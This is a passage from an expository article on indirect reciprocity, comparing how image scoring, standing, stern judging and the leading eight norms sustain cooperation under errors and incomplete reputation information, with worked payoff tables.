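The share shrinks by the same factor every round, and nothing brings it back up. *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Berger and Grüne, 2014) derives the same factor for discriminators who observe one past act of each recipient, and concludes that such a population always ends with nobody helping.

Assessment errors work in both directions, since some donors who refuse get a good name by mistake:

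next g = (1 − μ)g + μ(1 − g).

Here the distance between g and one half is multiplied by 1 − 2μ each round, so g settles at one half. The size of μ affects only how fast this happens. With μ = 0.001, g takes about 350 rounds to fall from 100% to 75%.

| Rounds played | Share good if only help fails (e = 0.05) | Share good if only assessments fail (μ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% |
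| 10 | 60% | 67% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% |
| 50 | 8% | 50% |

If each error has a 5% rate, the share settles at about 34%. A perception error that all observers share has the same effect as an assessment error, because under image scoring misperceiving the act always reverses the verdict.

Rare mistakes are therefore very different from no mistakes, provided that people live long enough. Glynatsi and colleagues call a norm self-cooperative if the rate of helping approaches 100% as errors become rarer. Image scoring is not self-cooperative, because discriminators who use it help only half the time, however small the error rate μ is.

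Tit For Tat has a similar weakness. If one of two Tit For Tat players fails to help by accident, the other retaliates, and the quarrel can go on for a long time, but it stays between those two. Under image scoring, anyone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, even if they had nothing to do with the original accident.

### What discriminators lose

Because bad names spread this way, a discriminator earned only 1.00 in the earlier example with μ = 0.05, while a rare ALLC player earned 1.85. Compared with the ALLC player, the discriminator saves 0.5 by refusing half of the recipients, but he loses 1.35 because he has a good name only 50% of the time instead of 95%.

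Takahashi and Mashima (2006), in *The importance of subjectivity in perceptual errors*, attribute the failure of image scoring to this difference. Discriminators sometimes hurt one another, while unconditional helpers escape most of the damage and multiply. Eventually, unconditional defectors (ALLD) can invade.

### Panchanathan and Boyd's proof

The standard reference for this result is *A tale of two defectors*, by Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd. It models an infinite population with no groups or neighbourhoods, in which everyone starts with a good reputation. In each round, every player acts as a donor to a randomly chosen recipient, and another round follows with probability w. The only mistakes occur when a player intends to help but fails.

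Suzuki and Akiyama summarise the result in *Three-person game facilitates indirect reciprocity under image scoring*: ALLC invades a population of discriminators because it avoids their mutual retaliation. Discriminators can also invade a population of ALLC, since they sometimes withhold help and still receive it from everyone. Selection therefore leads to a mixture of the two. If drift or another disturbance then lowers the share of discriminators, ALLD can invade, and it eventually takes over.

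Everyone in a new generation starts with a good reputation, so the damage from mistakes depends on how long people live. The next table shows the total payoffs in a population of discriminators, with b = 3, c = 1 and e = 0.05. The last column shows the share of discriminators in the mixture that selection leads to.

| Average number of rounds | Rare ALLC | DISC | Rare ALLD | DISC in the mixture |
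|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 2.85 | 70% |
| 10 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 2.85 | 39% |
| 50 | 88.0 | 27.5 | 2.85 | 36% |

An unconditional helper earns only about 1% more than a discriminator when players average two rounds, but more than three times as much when they average fifty. That many rounds may be unrealistic. Brandt and Sigmund (2005) point out in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* that in a small population, people who play many rounds would keep meeting the same partners, so direct reciprocity would also affect their behavior.

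Panchanathan and Boyd concluded that once errors occur, indirect reciprocity "cannot be based on an image-scoring strategy", but they found that standing is evolutionarily stable in the same model. They explained the difference by noting that observers using image scoring need to attend only to what others do, while those using standing also need information about intent.

Observers in these models can't see intent, so an observer who uses standing infers from the recipient's reputation whether a refusal was justified. This clears Carl, who refused someone with a bad name, but not Ana. Ben had a good name, so her failure to help him because of her broken leads looks the same as a selfish refusal. Standing therefore doesn't prevent the first bad name, but it stops people who refuse to help because of that name from getting bad names themselves.

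Researchers still accept the result about image scoring. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) cites it alongside Leimar and Hammerstein's work as a reason to doubt that image scoring can stabilise cooperation when people make mistakes.

### Why the mixture forms, and why defectors can enter it

Unconditional helpers at first raise everyone's payoff. In the example with μ = 0.05, selection favours ALLC until the share of discriminators falls to 37%. At that point, about 93% of players have a good name and everyone earns 1.94, up from 1.00 when all were discriminators. Sigmund explains that a discriminator with a bad name needs someone he can help before he can recover his good name. Unconditional helpers nearly always have good names, so they give him that opportunity.

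Brandt and Sigmund worked out how the shares of all three strategies change. They assumed that a strategy spreads at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average (the replicator equation). Players enter the population one at a time and take both roles in each round. A discriminator knows the recipient's last act with probability q and trusts strangers. Intended help fails with probability e.

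In this model, the payoffs always satisfy

P(DISC) − P(ALLD) = H × [P(ALLC) − P(ALLD)],

where H is the share of recipients whom a discriminator is willing to help. Under image scoring every attempt to help is worth the same on average. An ALLC player always makes the attempt, an ALLD player never does, and a discriminator does so in a share H of cases.

Whether an attempt pays depends on the share x of discriminators in the population. It pays if x is greater than

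c/[wbq(1 − e)].

As before, ALLC earns the most above this threshold and ALLD below it. At the threshold itself, all three earn the same.

With b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9 and q = 1, mistakes hardly move the threshold, which is 37% if help never fails and 39% if it fails one time in twenty. But they change what happens above the threshold. Without mistakes or defectors, H is 1, and a population with 80% discriminators stays at 80%, apart from drift. Mistakes make H smaller than 1, so ALLC earns more than DISC, and selection reduces the share of discriminators until it reaches the threshold.

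Selection reduces the discriminators' safety margin against defectors until none is left, and at that point defectors earn as much as everyone else.

In their earlier paper on moral hazard, Brandt and Sigmund found that this three-way tie holds under many variations of their model. It occurs whatever the distribution of the number of rounds, and even if the strategies differ in how often their help fails. It also occurs whether discriminators trust strangers or refuse them, and whether or not they help bad recipients when their own reputation is bad. Many of these change how often a discriminator helps, but none gives him a reason to care whom he helps. A mixture can resist defectors under some other assumptions, for example if everyone plays the same fixed number of rounds in step.

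### How long the mixture lasts

According to the fuller analysis in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, the mixture can recover after the share of discriminators falls below the threshold, although the earlier paper states that defectors always take over in that case. Below the threshold, players do better by helping less, so discriminators, who help slightly less often than ALLC players, earn slightly more than they do. The discriminators' share therefore rises again if there are few defectors, but defectors earn the most and multiply much faster.

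When everyone's last act is known (q = 1), one quantity stays constant as the shares change:

x/yᵉ,

where y is the share of defectors. With e = 0.05, the share of discriminators can rise by 1% of its value only if the number of defectors rises by about 22%.

With b = 3, c = 1, e = 0.05 and very long lives, the threshold is 35%. Suppose that one player in a thousand is a defector, and that chance replaces some discriminators with unconditional helpers until only 30% of players are discriminators. Selection brings the discriminators back to 35%, but by then 2.3% of players are defectors. If chance lowers the discriminators' share to 30% again, they recover again, but defectors then make up 53% of the population. After a third such drop, the discriminators do not recover. The unconditional helpers die out, everyone left has a bad reputation, and nobody helps. A single drop to below about 25%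 would have had the same result.

Chance can also raise the share of discriminators above the threshold. Selection then lowers it again and removes defectors. The population moves back and forth along a line of equilibria, which all have 35% discriminators but different numbers of defectors, until one disturbance pushes it too far.

If discriminators sometimes lack information, part of this line is unstable. With q = 0.9, for example, the threshold is 39%, and small dips correct themselves only while defectors make up less than about 19% of the population. Above that share, even a slight dip eventually leaves only defectors, because discriminators help defectors they don't recognise.

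Sigmund concludes that cooperation can last for some time in this model but must eventually break down. The model doesn't specify how long this takes, which probably depends heavily on population size. If each generation is a random sample of the one before, a share of 35% typically changes by about 5 percentage points per generation in a population of 100, so a drop to 30% would be common. In a population of 10,000, the typical change is half a point, and a drop to 30% in one generation would almost never happen. Defectors could still increase through many small drops, but much more slowly.

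### Is image scoring stable if nobody makes mistakes?

Berger and Grüne note that whether a strategy is stable depends heavily on which alternatives the model allows. This matters most when there are no mistakes.

Leimar and Hammerstein's invader succeeds even if nobody makes mistakes, but only if scores can take more than two values. If reputations are only good or bad and lives are long, refusing a good recipient saves a player 1 but loses 3 on average. No other action rule then earns more than DISC in a population of discriminators who all have good reputations. A mutant can at best earn the same, by always helping.

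With two reputations and no mistakes, selection doesn't remove the discriminators. They still aren't strictly stable, because ALLC can spread by drift and allow defectors to invade. But drift is slow in large populations, while the advantage that mistakes give to ALLC doesn't depend on population size.

Defectors can do some of the same damage as mistakes, since they also create people with bad names. Brandt and Sigmund examined the case in which help never fails and everyone's last act is known. If the share of discriminators is above the threshold, the defectors die out, but unconditional helpers (ALLC) take all of their places. Suppose a wave of mutation turns a population of two-thirds discriminators and one-third unconditional helpers into one with 10% defectors, 60% discriminators and 30% unconditional helpers. Once the defectors have gone, the population is 60% discriminators and 40%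 unconditional helpers. The discriminators' share has fallen from 67% to 60% although nobody made a mistake, and further waves would lower it again.

When the number of rounds is fixed, frequent invasions protect cooperation because discriminators can refuse to help defectors in the last round without losing help later. They can't do this if another round is always possible.

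## How do rules that excuse justified defection repair the incentive?

Under image scoring, refusing Dora damages Carl's reputation as much as refusing Ben damages Ana's. Sugden described a way to avoid this in 1986, twelve years before Nowak and Sigmund introduced image scoring. In his account, observers consider whom a donor refused before they think worse of the donor.

### Good and bad standing

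Sugden studied a mutual aid game, which resembles the donation game except that several donors can help the same recipient. Everyone is in either good or bad standing, and people help only those in good standing. Podder, Righi and Takács (2021), in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, describe how standing changes:

- You lose good standing by refusing someone who has it.
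- You keep it if you refuse someone in bad standing.
- Once you have lost it, you regain it by helping someone in good standing.

Ana therefore loses her good standing when she refuses Ben, and Carl keeps his when he refuses Dora. Ana can recover by lending her jump leads to the next neighbour in good standing who asks.

This leaves open what observers should think if Carl helps Dora. Marietta Leina (2024), in *Three essays on indirect reciprocity*, distinguishes Sugden's version of standing from a less strict one that Leimar and Hammerstein used, and notes that biologists call such strategies names like "stern judging" and "simple standing". Carl keeps his good name if observers use simple standing, but loses it if they use stern judging, because they then call a donor good only for helping someone good or refusing someone bad.

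| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps Ben (good) | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses Ben (good) | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps Dora (bad) | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses Dora (bad) | Bad | Good | Good |

All three rules treat Ben's donors alike. They differ only in how observers judge people who deal with Dora.

### Why Carl now prefers to refuse Dora

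A donor does better by helping when the reputation he gains is worth more than c. Under simple standing and stern judging, as under image scoring, observers give a donor a new reputation each time he decides whether to help, regardless of his old one. A good reputation therefore still lasts until his next turn as donor, and among discriminators it is still worth b, or 3.

With an assessment error of μ = 0.05, an action that counts as good under the rule raises the donor's chance of a good name by 0.9 compared with one that counts as bad, and this increase is worth 2.7. The table shows what a donor gains by helping instead of refusing, after subtracting the cost of 1.

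| Recipient | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (good) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Dora (bad) | 1.7 | −1.0 | −3.7 |

Under simple standing, Carl has the same chance of a good name whether he helps Dora or refuses her, so refusing leaves him better off by 1. Under stern judging, refusing saves him the same 1 and also avoids a loss of reputation worth 2.7. Under both rules, a selfish donor now does best by helping Ben and refusing Dora, which is what a discriminator does.

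The value of 3 assumes that people play many rounds. Leimar and Hammerstein allowed for shorter lives and found that, without perception errors, standing is stable if

rb > c, where r = (m − 1)/(n + m − 1).

Here n is the size of the group and m is the number of encounters in a generation. We can read r as the number of times a donor can expect to be a recipient before he is next a donor or the encounters end. This reading is exact if each encounter has the same chance of being the last and m is the average number of encounters. In a group of 100 with 500 encounters, r is 0.83. With b = 3, a good name is worth 2.5, well above the cost of 1.

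The condition is easy to meet. With b = 3 and c = 1, a group of 100 needs slightly more than 51 encounters, or about one per person. Nowak and Sigmund's long simulation, in which discriminators kept declining, had 300 encounters per generation and a benefit ten times the cost.

### What each strategy earns

The next table gives the average payoffs of rare players in a population of discriminators, over one turn in each role, with μ = 0.05. The values come from the formulas that Glynatsi and colleagues use to check their theorem.

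| Player | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator (DISC) | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| ALLC | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.72 |
| Reverse discriminator | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| ALLD | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Discriminators gain most from the change of rule. Under simple standing, they get a good reputation both by helping good recipients and by refusing bad ones, unless observers make a mistake, so they have one 95% of the time. They help 95% of recipients, which gives them a payoff of 0.95 × 2 = 1.90. An ALLC player has a good reputation just as often but also helps the remaining 5%, which lowers the payoff to 1.85.

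An unconditional cooperator (ALLC) earns only 0.05 less than a discriminator (DISC), or μc less in general. The difference comes entirely from helping people with bad reputations, so it disappears if there are none. Without mistakes or defectors, ALLC and DISC earn the same under simple standing, as they do under image scoring, and ALLC can still spread by drift. With μ = 0.001, the difference would be 0.001, which would hardly matter compared with chance in a group of 100.

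Stern judging gives an ALLC player a larger disadvantage, 0.185, because the player also loses their good reputation whenever they help someone bad. Glynatsi and colleagues compared the two rules against all 15 alternative action rules and found that, on average, mutants lose more under stern judging. Because both rules are stable under exactly the same conditions, they suggest that these larger losses may explain why stern judging often does best in evolutionary simulations.

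Under simple standing, discriminators get higher payoffs than ALLC players however common each type is, because both types have good reputations equally often but ALLC players help more often. Defectors can still spread if discriminators fall below 37% of the population, the same threshold as under image scoring. But selection raises the share of discriminators under simple standing, whereas under image scoring it lowers their share until it reaches that threshold. A few defectors even increase discriminators' advantage over ALLC players, since they give discriminators more people to refuse.

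### What becomes of a mistake

Under simple standing, the damage from Ana's broken jump leads stops with her own bad name. If g is the share of players with a good name and intended help fails with probability e, the share after another round is

next g = 1 − eg,

because a donor ends up with a bad name only if he tries to help someone good and fails. With e = 0.05, g settles at about 95%. Under image scoring with the same error, it falls to zero.

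Murase and Hilbe, in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (2023), count how many refusals a mistake causes when mistakes are rare. Under simple standing, stern judging and six related norms, a player with an undeserved bad reputation is refused help once on average, because he can expect one turn as recipient before his next turn as donor, when he can regain a good reputation. If the mistake was a failure to help, that failure is a second loss of cooperation.

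This is why standing is stable in Panchanathan and Boyd's model, while image scoring is not. *A tale of two defectors* adds that the outcome depends heavily on how much information people have. It also models dealings between strangers and predicts that if indirect reciprocity evolves, selection should favour trusting strangers.

### The search through 4,096 norms

Standing was one proposed rule, and others might work as well or better. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa tested every possibility up to third order by combining each of the 16 action rules with each of the 256 assessment rules. They assumed public reputations and occasional mistakes. A combination passed if a population that followed it kept helping and no rare mutant with another action rule could invade. They analysed the successful combinations further in *The leading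 eight* (2006).

Eight norms passed. According to Podder and colleagues, populations that follow them earn close to the maximum of b − c even if the benefit only slightly exceeds the cost. Most of the 4,096 norms have a duplicate, because "good" and "bad" are only labels and swapping them throughout a norm doesn't change anyone's behavior. Counting each pair once leaves 2,080 norms, so the proportion that passed is almost twice as high as 8 out of 4,096.

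Murase and Hilbe later repeated the search by computer. They set the rate of each kind of error to one in a thousand and discarded any norm under which people would help less than 98% of the time if everybody followed it. They tested the remaining norms against all 15 alternative action rules to find the benefit-to-cost ratios at which no mutant could do better. The search recovered the leading eight and found 16 more norms that need a larger benefit.

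### What the eight have in common

| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Reputation if he helps | Reputation if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Depends on the verdicts | Varies | Varies |

Three entries in the last two columns can be either good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. The verdicts also determine what the donor should do when both players are bad. He should help only if helping would restore his good reputation and refusing would not.

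Ohtsuki and Iwasa's eight norms share four principles, which correspond to the fixed entries.

**Keep cooperating.** Good donors help good recipients and stay good. Nearly all encounters in a healthy population are of this kind.

These rules identify defectors by giving a bad reputation to anyone who refuses to help a good recipient, whatever their own reputation was before. Otherwise, Ana would save 1 by refusing to help Ben and lose nothing.

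**Excuse punishment.** A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. This is the entry that image scoring gets wrong.

The rules need to let a donor with a bad reputation regain a good one by helping a good recipient. Otherwise, each mistake would leave another person with a permanently bad reputation, and eventually hardly anyone would qualify for help.

The entry for helping a bad recipient can vary because Carl has no reason to help Dora either way. Refusing keeps him good, so he gains nothing by helping her if that also keeps him good, and he is worse off if it makes him bad. The entries for two bad players can vary because such players seldom meet when mistakes are rare.

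### Where the eight differ

The next table lists the eight norms by their usual numbers and, where they have them, their names.

| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | What a bad donor does with a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad | Helps |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | Helps |
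| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | Refuses |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuses |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuses |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuses |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuses |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuses |

Only simple standing and stern judging are second-order norms. Under the other six, observers must also know the donor's previous reputation.

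That extra information closes a loophole in L3 to L6, which let a bad donor gain a good reputation by refusing another bad player, although he has given up nothing. An ALLD player refuses everybody, so he gains a good reputation whenever he meets a bad recipient. This is why ALLD earns 0.29 under simple standing and only 0.15 under image scoring. Under staying (L7), a bad donor remains bad after refusing a bad recipient, and ALLD's payoff falls back to about 0.16.

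The loophole matters little while defectors are rare, but when they are common, they often meet one another, and each refusal improves the refuser's reputation. Suppose that 80% of the population are defectors, the other 20% follow one of the eight norms, nobody makes mistakes and everyone lives long. The average payoffs over one turn in each role are as follows.

| Norm | Payoff of those who follow the norm | Payoff of defectors |
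|---|---|---|
| L3 to L6 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| L1, L2, L7 and L8 | 0.40 | 0 |

Under L3 to L6, defectors have a good reputation 44% of the time, and discriminators waste much of their help on them. With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators must make up more than a third of the population to do better than defectors. Under the other four norms, a defector loses his good reputation the first time he refuses a good recipient and never regains it, so in this idealised case those who follow the norm always do better.

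Podder and colleagues found a similar division when they simulated the eight norms on networks, with b = 2 and c = 1. With complete and accurate information, all eight kept cooperation high even though a new defector appeared about once every ten time steps. When the simulation began with many defectors, L1, L2, L7 and L8 could establish cooperation from a small minority, while L3 to L6 could do so only when the share of defectors was smaller. A likely reason is that an observer who excuses every refusal of a bad recipient also excuses defectors who refused for selfish reasons.

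### Sixteen more lenient norms

Murase and Hilbe call the additional norms from their search the "secondary sixteen". These norms differ from the leading eight in how a bad donor recovers his reputation. When he meets a good recipient, he refuses to help, and observers judge him good anyway.

| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Reputation if he helps | Reputation if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
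| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Good | Refuse | Varies | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Depends on the verdicts | Varies | Varies |

Under the most lenient of the sixteen rules, which Murase and Hilbe call "Forgiver", a donor gets a bad reputation only by refusing to help a good recipient while his own reputation is good. His reputation becomes good again the next time he is a donor, whether or not he helps.

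This leniency makes defection cheaper. A player with a bad name misses b on average before his next turn as donor, but on that turn he saves c, because nobody expects him to help. A good name is therefore worth only b − c. For Ana to prefer helping Ben, this must exceed the cost of helping him, so

b − c > c, or b > 2c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a good reputation is worth 2, and cooperation is stable. If b falls to 1.5, a good reputation is worth 0.5, and Ana does better by refusing Ben. The leading eight would still be stable in that case because a bad donor must give up c to recover, so a good reputation remains worth b.

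The more lenient norms also recover less well from mistakes. One undeserved bad reputation causes two refusals on average, because someone refuses to help the person who has it, and that person then refuses to help someone else. Murase and Hilbe think the leading eight seem more natural because people in many cultures make costly apologies. They speculate that human norms may have evolved where the benefits of cooperation were fairly low compared with its costs.

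### Why every such norm excuses Carl

The leading eight and the secondary sixteen differ in many ways, but under all 24 norms a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays good. Murase and Hilbe show that this must hold for every norm up to third order that has fixed verdicts, changes only the donor's reputation, is strictly stable and leads to nearly full cooperation when errors are rare.

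Under such a norm, nearly everybody must have the same reputation, which we can call "good". If good and bad players were both common, people would have to help both kinds to help nearly all the time. They would then be unconditional helpers, and defectors could invade.

Good donors must refuse bad recipients, since a bad name would otherwise have no consequences. Suppose Dora has a bad name and everyone around her is good. Whenever she needs help, a good donor refuses her. If observers give that donor a bad name, each of Dora's turns as recipient adds one bad name to the population, while each of her turns as donor removes at most one, her own. Both kinds of turn are equally frequent, so the number of bad names doesn't fall on average. New mistakes keep adding to it, so the population cannot stay good. With fixed verdicts, the population can stay good only if observers excuse the refusal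 every time and Dora regains her good name on her next turn as donor.

This argument concerns the spread of bad names, but a rule can fix Carl's incentive, the original problem with image scoring, without stopping that spread. Under a rule called "shunning", observers give Carl a bad name whether he helps Dora or refuses. Since his reputation suffers either way, he prefers to refuse her and save the 1, and he still prefers to help Ben. Discriminators are strictly stable by the test of Glynatsi and colleagues. With μ = 0.05 they earn 1.00, while a rare ALLC player earns 0.50 and a rare ALLD player 0.15. Yet bad names spread just as they do under image scoring, and half of all recipients get no help.

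Observers can give Carl the right incentive just by making sure that he gains less from helping Dora than the help costs him. They must also let him refuse her without losing his good reputation if cooperation is to continue after mistakes.

There is an exception if observers update the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. Murase and Hilbe examined all 524,800 distinct norms of this kind and found 2,944 that are stable and cooperative. Under 384 of these, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient gets a bad reputation, but the recipient gets a good one for having been refused. If Carl refuses Dora, he in effect takes over her bad reputation, so the number of bad reputations stays the same, then falls when he next acts as donor.

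Cooperation requires a larger benefit under these norms. Under those that let Carl recover only by helping someone good, a bad reputation lasts only until his next encounter, whether he is donor or recipient. He has an even chance of being the recipient and losing b, so a good reputation is worth b/2, and cooperation is stable only if b > 2c. Under the rest of the 384 norms, Carl can recover by refusing to help someone good, and b must exceed 3c.

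## How reliably must observers recognise a justified refusal?

Under the leading eight, observers excuse Carl because they know that Dora has a bad reputation. Image scoring doesn't require that knowledge, which may be hard to get even if everyone shares one opinion of each person.

### A label in place of a history

Suppose Dora got her bad reputation by refusing Emil. Whether that refusal was selfish depends on Emil's reputation, which depends on how he treated someone else, and so on. Clark and colleagues object to standing because working out one person's standing takes information about this endless chain of partners, which many societies probably lack.

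How far back an observer must look depends on the rule. Under simple standing, help always earns a good reputation, so the search can stop at the first person who helped. Under stern judging, the search has no such stopping point, because helping a bad recipient is wrong, and a single mistake about someone in the chain reverses every later verdict.

Shared reputations make the search unnecessary. If everyone already calls Dora bad, an observer can label Carl using only his act and Dora's one-bit label ("good" or "bad"), instead of the whole history. The next observer can then use Carl's label in the same way.

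But someone has to maintain the labels. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, point out that online marketplaces have an authority that does this, as did communities of medieval merchants. Elsewhere people rely on gossip, which may be inaccurate or not reach everyone.

### The recognition threshold

Suppose observers recognise a justified refusal with probability λ and otherwise judge it as selfish. They always approve of help and disapprove of selfish refusals. We can derive a threshold for λ from Glynatsi and colleagues' theorem, though they don't give one themselves.

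Carl saves c by refusing Dora. With probability 1 − λ he also loses his good name, which is worth b among discriminators. If other errors are very rare, refusing her is the better choice when (1 − λ)b < c, that is, when

λ > 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, observers must recognise more than two thirds of justified refusals.

| Benefit divided by cost | Justified refusals that observers must recognise |
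|---|---|
| 1.5 | more than 33% |
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 3 | more than 67% |
| 10 | more than 90% |

A larger benefit means that observers must recognise justified refusals more reliably, even though it usually makes cooperation easier. This is because Carl loses more from being misjudged when a good reputation is worth more.

The same number limits how often observers may excuse selfish refusals. If they excuse Ana's selfish refusal with probability σ, she does better by helping Ben only if (1 − σ)b > c, which means σ < 1 − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, observers must excuse more than two thirds of justified refusals and fewer than two thirds of selfish ones.

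Observers can therefore be quite bad at telling justified refusals from selfish ones. If they excuse 70% of justified refusals and 60% of selfish ones, Carl gains 0.1 by refusing Dora and Ana gains 0.2 by helping Ben, so discriminators are strictly stable. If they instead excuse 60% of justified refusals and no selfish ones, they distinguish the two far better, but Carl does better to help Dora.

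### When recognition falls short

The next table shows average payoffs over one turn in each role in a population of discriminators, with an assessment error of μ = 0.05. The first row is image scoring and the last is simple standing.

| Justified refusals recognised | Discriminators with a good name | Payoff of a discriminator | Payoff of a rare ALLC player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.85 |
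| 25% | 85% | 1.69 | 1.85 |
| 50% | 91% | 1.82 | 1.85 |
| 63% | 92.5% | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 100% | 95% | 1.90 | 1.85 |

The threshold is 63% here instead of 67%, because assessment errors make Carl's reputation depend a little less on what he does.

Even modest recognition greatly limits the spread of bad names. As assessment errors become rarer, the share of discriminators with a good name approaches 100% for any λ above zero. Carl's incentive is harder to fix. If observers recognise half of all justified refusals, discriminators help one another 91% of the time, but ALLC players still earn slightly more than discriminators and become more common.

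They don't replace the discriminators, though. If a share x of the population discriminates, a good name is worth xb, so it loses value as ALLC spreads. ALLC stops spreading when x has fallen to

c/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − λ)b].

Defectors can invade only if the share of discriminators falls below a threshold. With partial recognition, selection keeps that share at 1/(1 − λ) times the threshold. When λ = 0.5, the share is 74%, twice the threshold of 37%. Under image scoring, the share equals the threshold.

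Glynatsi and colleagues leave such mixtures to future work. But if this extension of their method is right, discriminators who fail the strict test can still keep defectors out as part of a mixture.

### If observers disapprove of helping Dora

Carl has less reason to help Dora if doing so may damage his reputation. Suppose that helping her earns him a good name with probability κ. The requirement then becomes

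λ > κ − c/b.

If observers always disapprove of helping her, κ is 0 and Carl prefers to refuse whatever λ is. If λ is also 0, the norm is shunning, which gives Carl the right incentive but lets bad reputations spread.

An observer who fails to recognise a justified refusal may simply not know that Dora is bad. If he assumes that she is good, he will also approve of Carl for helping her. Under stern judging κ is then 1 − λ, and the requirement is

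λ > (1 − c/b)/2.

With b = 3 and c = 1, observers must recognise more than a third of justified refusals, compared with more than two thirds when everyone approves of helping the person who was refused.

### How much error can the leading eight withstand?

Carl's incentive depends on λ, but other errors can also weaken Ana's reason to help Ben. Her decision matters less to her reputation if intended help often fails, if observers often mistake refusal for help, or if they often assign the wrong reputation. Glynatsi and colleagues show that simple standing and stern judging are stable if and only if

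b/c > 1/[(1 − δ)(1 − e)(1 − 2μ)],

where δ is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. They assume that observers never make the opposite mistake. If all three errors have a rate of 5%, the benefit must be at least about 1.23 times the cost.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the two norms remain stable until all three rates reach about 22%. But a stable norm doesn't guarantee much help. Under simple standing, recipients get help in about 87% of encounters when all three rates are 5%, but in only 58% when they are 20%.

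The formulas in the same paper give these minimum ratios for all eight norms when each error has a rate of 5%:

| Norm | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|
| L7 (staying), L8 (judging) | 1.12 |
| L3 (simple standing), L4, L6 (stern judging) | 1.23 |
| L5 | 1.24 |
| L1 (standing) | 1.25 |
| L2 (consistent standing) | 1.26 |

The staying and judging norms withstand errors best because a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient remains bad. Bad reputations therefore last longer, and players have more reason to avoid them. Under the standing and consistent standing norms, bad donors help bad recipients, which makes a bad reputation slightly less harmful. The differences are small, and a benefit of three times the cost is ample for all eight norms.

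Agents must also give enough weight to future payoffs. Geng and colleagues find that when agents know almost every reputation, learning can sustain all eight norms if this weight, γ, exceeds c/b.

### Missing an act and not knowing a reputation

Sigmund distinguishes the case where Alice does not know Bob at all from the case where she knows him but missed his last action. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, show that under public assessment only the first makes cooperation harder.

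Suppose observers see only one act in four, and a donor keeps his old reputation when nobody sees what he does. A good reputation then lasts for four turns as donor on average instead of one, so it is worth 12 instead of 3. But each act is only a quarter as likely to affect the donor's reputation. The expected effect is still 12 × ¼ = 3, so the incentives don't change, and neither does the share of players with a good reputation. Kim and Murase prove this for every norm up to third order.

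The result assumes that people play for a long time. A player with a bad reputation who expects to leave before anyone sees him help has no reason to help. The result also assumes that everyone misses the same acts, since otherwise their opinions would begin to differ.

Not knowing the recipient's reputation is more serious. Kim and Murase use a model from Nakamura and Masuda in which the donor and the observers all know it with probability q, and otherwise none of them do. For nearly everyone to get help, donors must help people whose reputation they don't know. A player with a bad name then loses b only when the donor knows about it, so a good name is worth qb. A good name doesn't last longer to make up for this, as it does when observers miss acts. Cooperation therefore requires qb > c, which is Nowak and Sigmund's condition q > c/b.

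Nakamura and Masuda tested all 512 combinations of action rule and second-order assessment rule in this model. Apart from duplicates with the labels swapped, only three were both strictly stable and cooperative. In all three, donors help good and unknown recipients and refuse bad ones. The assessment rules extend simple standing, stern judging and shunning, and under each, a donor who refuses an unknown recipient gets a bad reputation.

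This suspicion becomes a problem for Carl if he knows about Dora and the observer doesn't. Suppose each of them knows her reputation with probability q, independently of the other, and the observer uses the suspicious version of simple standing. He then recognises Carl's justified refusal with probability λ = q. Since a good name is worth qb, the test of Glynatsi and colleagues implies that Carl does better to refuse Dora if

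q(1 − q)b < c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, this always holds because q(1 − q) is never more than ¼, so cooperation requires only that q exceed 1/3, as before. But with b = 10, Carl does better by helping Dora whenever q is between about 11% and 89%.

Observers could instead excuse any refusal when they don't know the recipient's reputation. They would never misjudge Carl, but they would also excuse Ana whenever they didn't know Ben's reputation. For Ana to prefer helping Ben, q²b must exceed c, so with b = 3 and c = 1, q must be above 58%. Nakamura and Masuda found a similar trade-off in their search. Most of the suspicious norms can sustain cooperation when people know fewer reputations, while the trustful ones are more efficient.

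### What costly punishment adds

Donors in some models have a third option. They can punish the recipient, paying α to lower the recipient's payoff by β. If donors punish bad recipients instead of just refusing them, a good name is worth more, because it also protects its owner from punishment. When people know only some reputations, Kim and Murase find that cooperation can then be stable if

q(b + β) > max{c, α}.

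With b = 3, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 4, people need to know only one reputation in seven, instead of one in three. Donors still help anyone whose reputation they don't know, which Kim and Murase compare to "innocent until proven guilty". If errors are rare, few people have bad reputations, so donors seldom punish and punishment lowers payoffs only slightly.

Punishment doesn't help with every kind of error:

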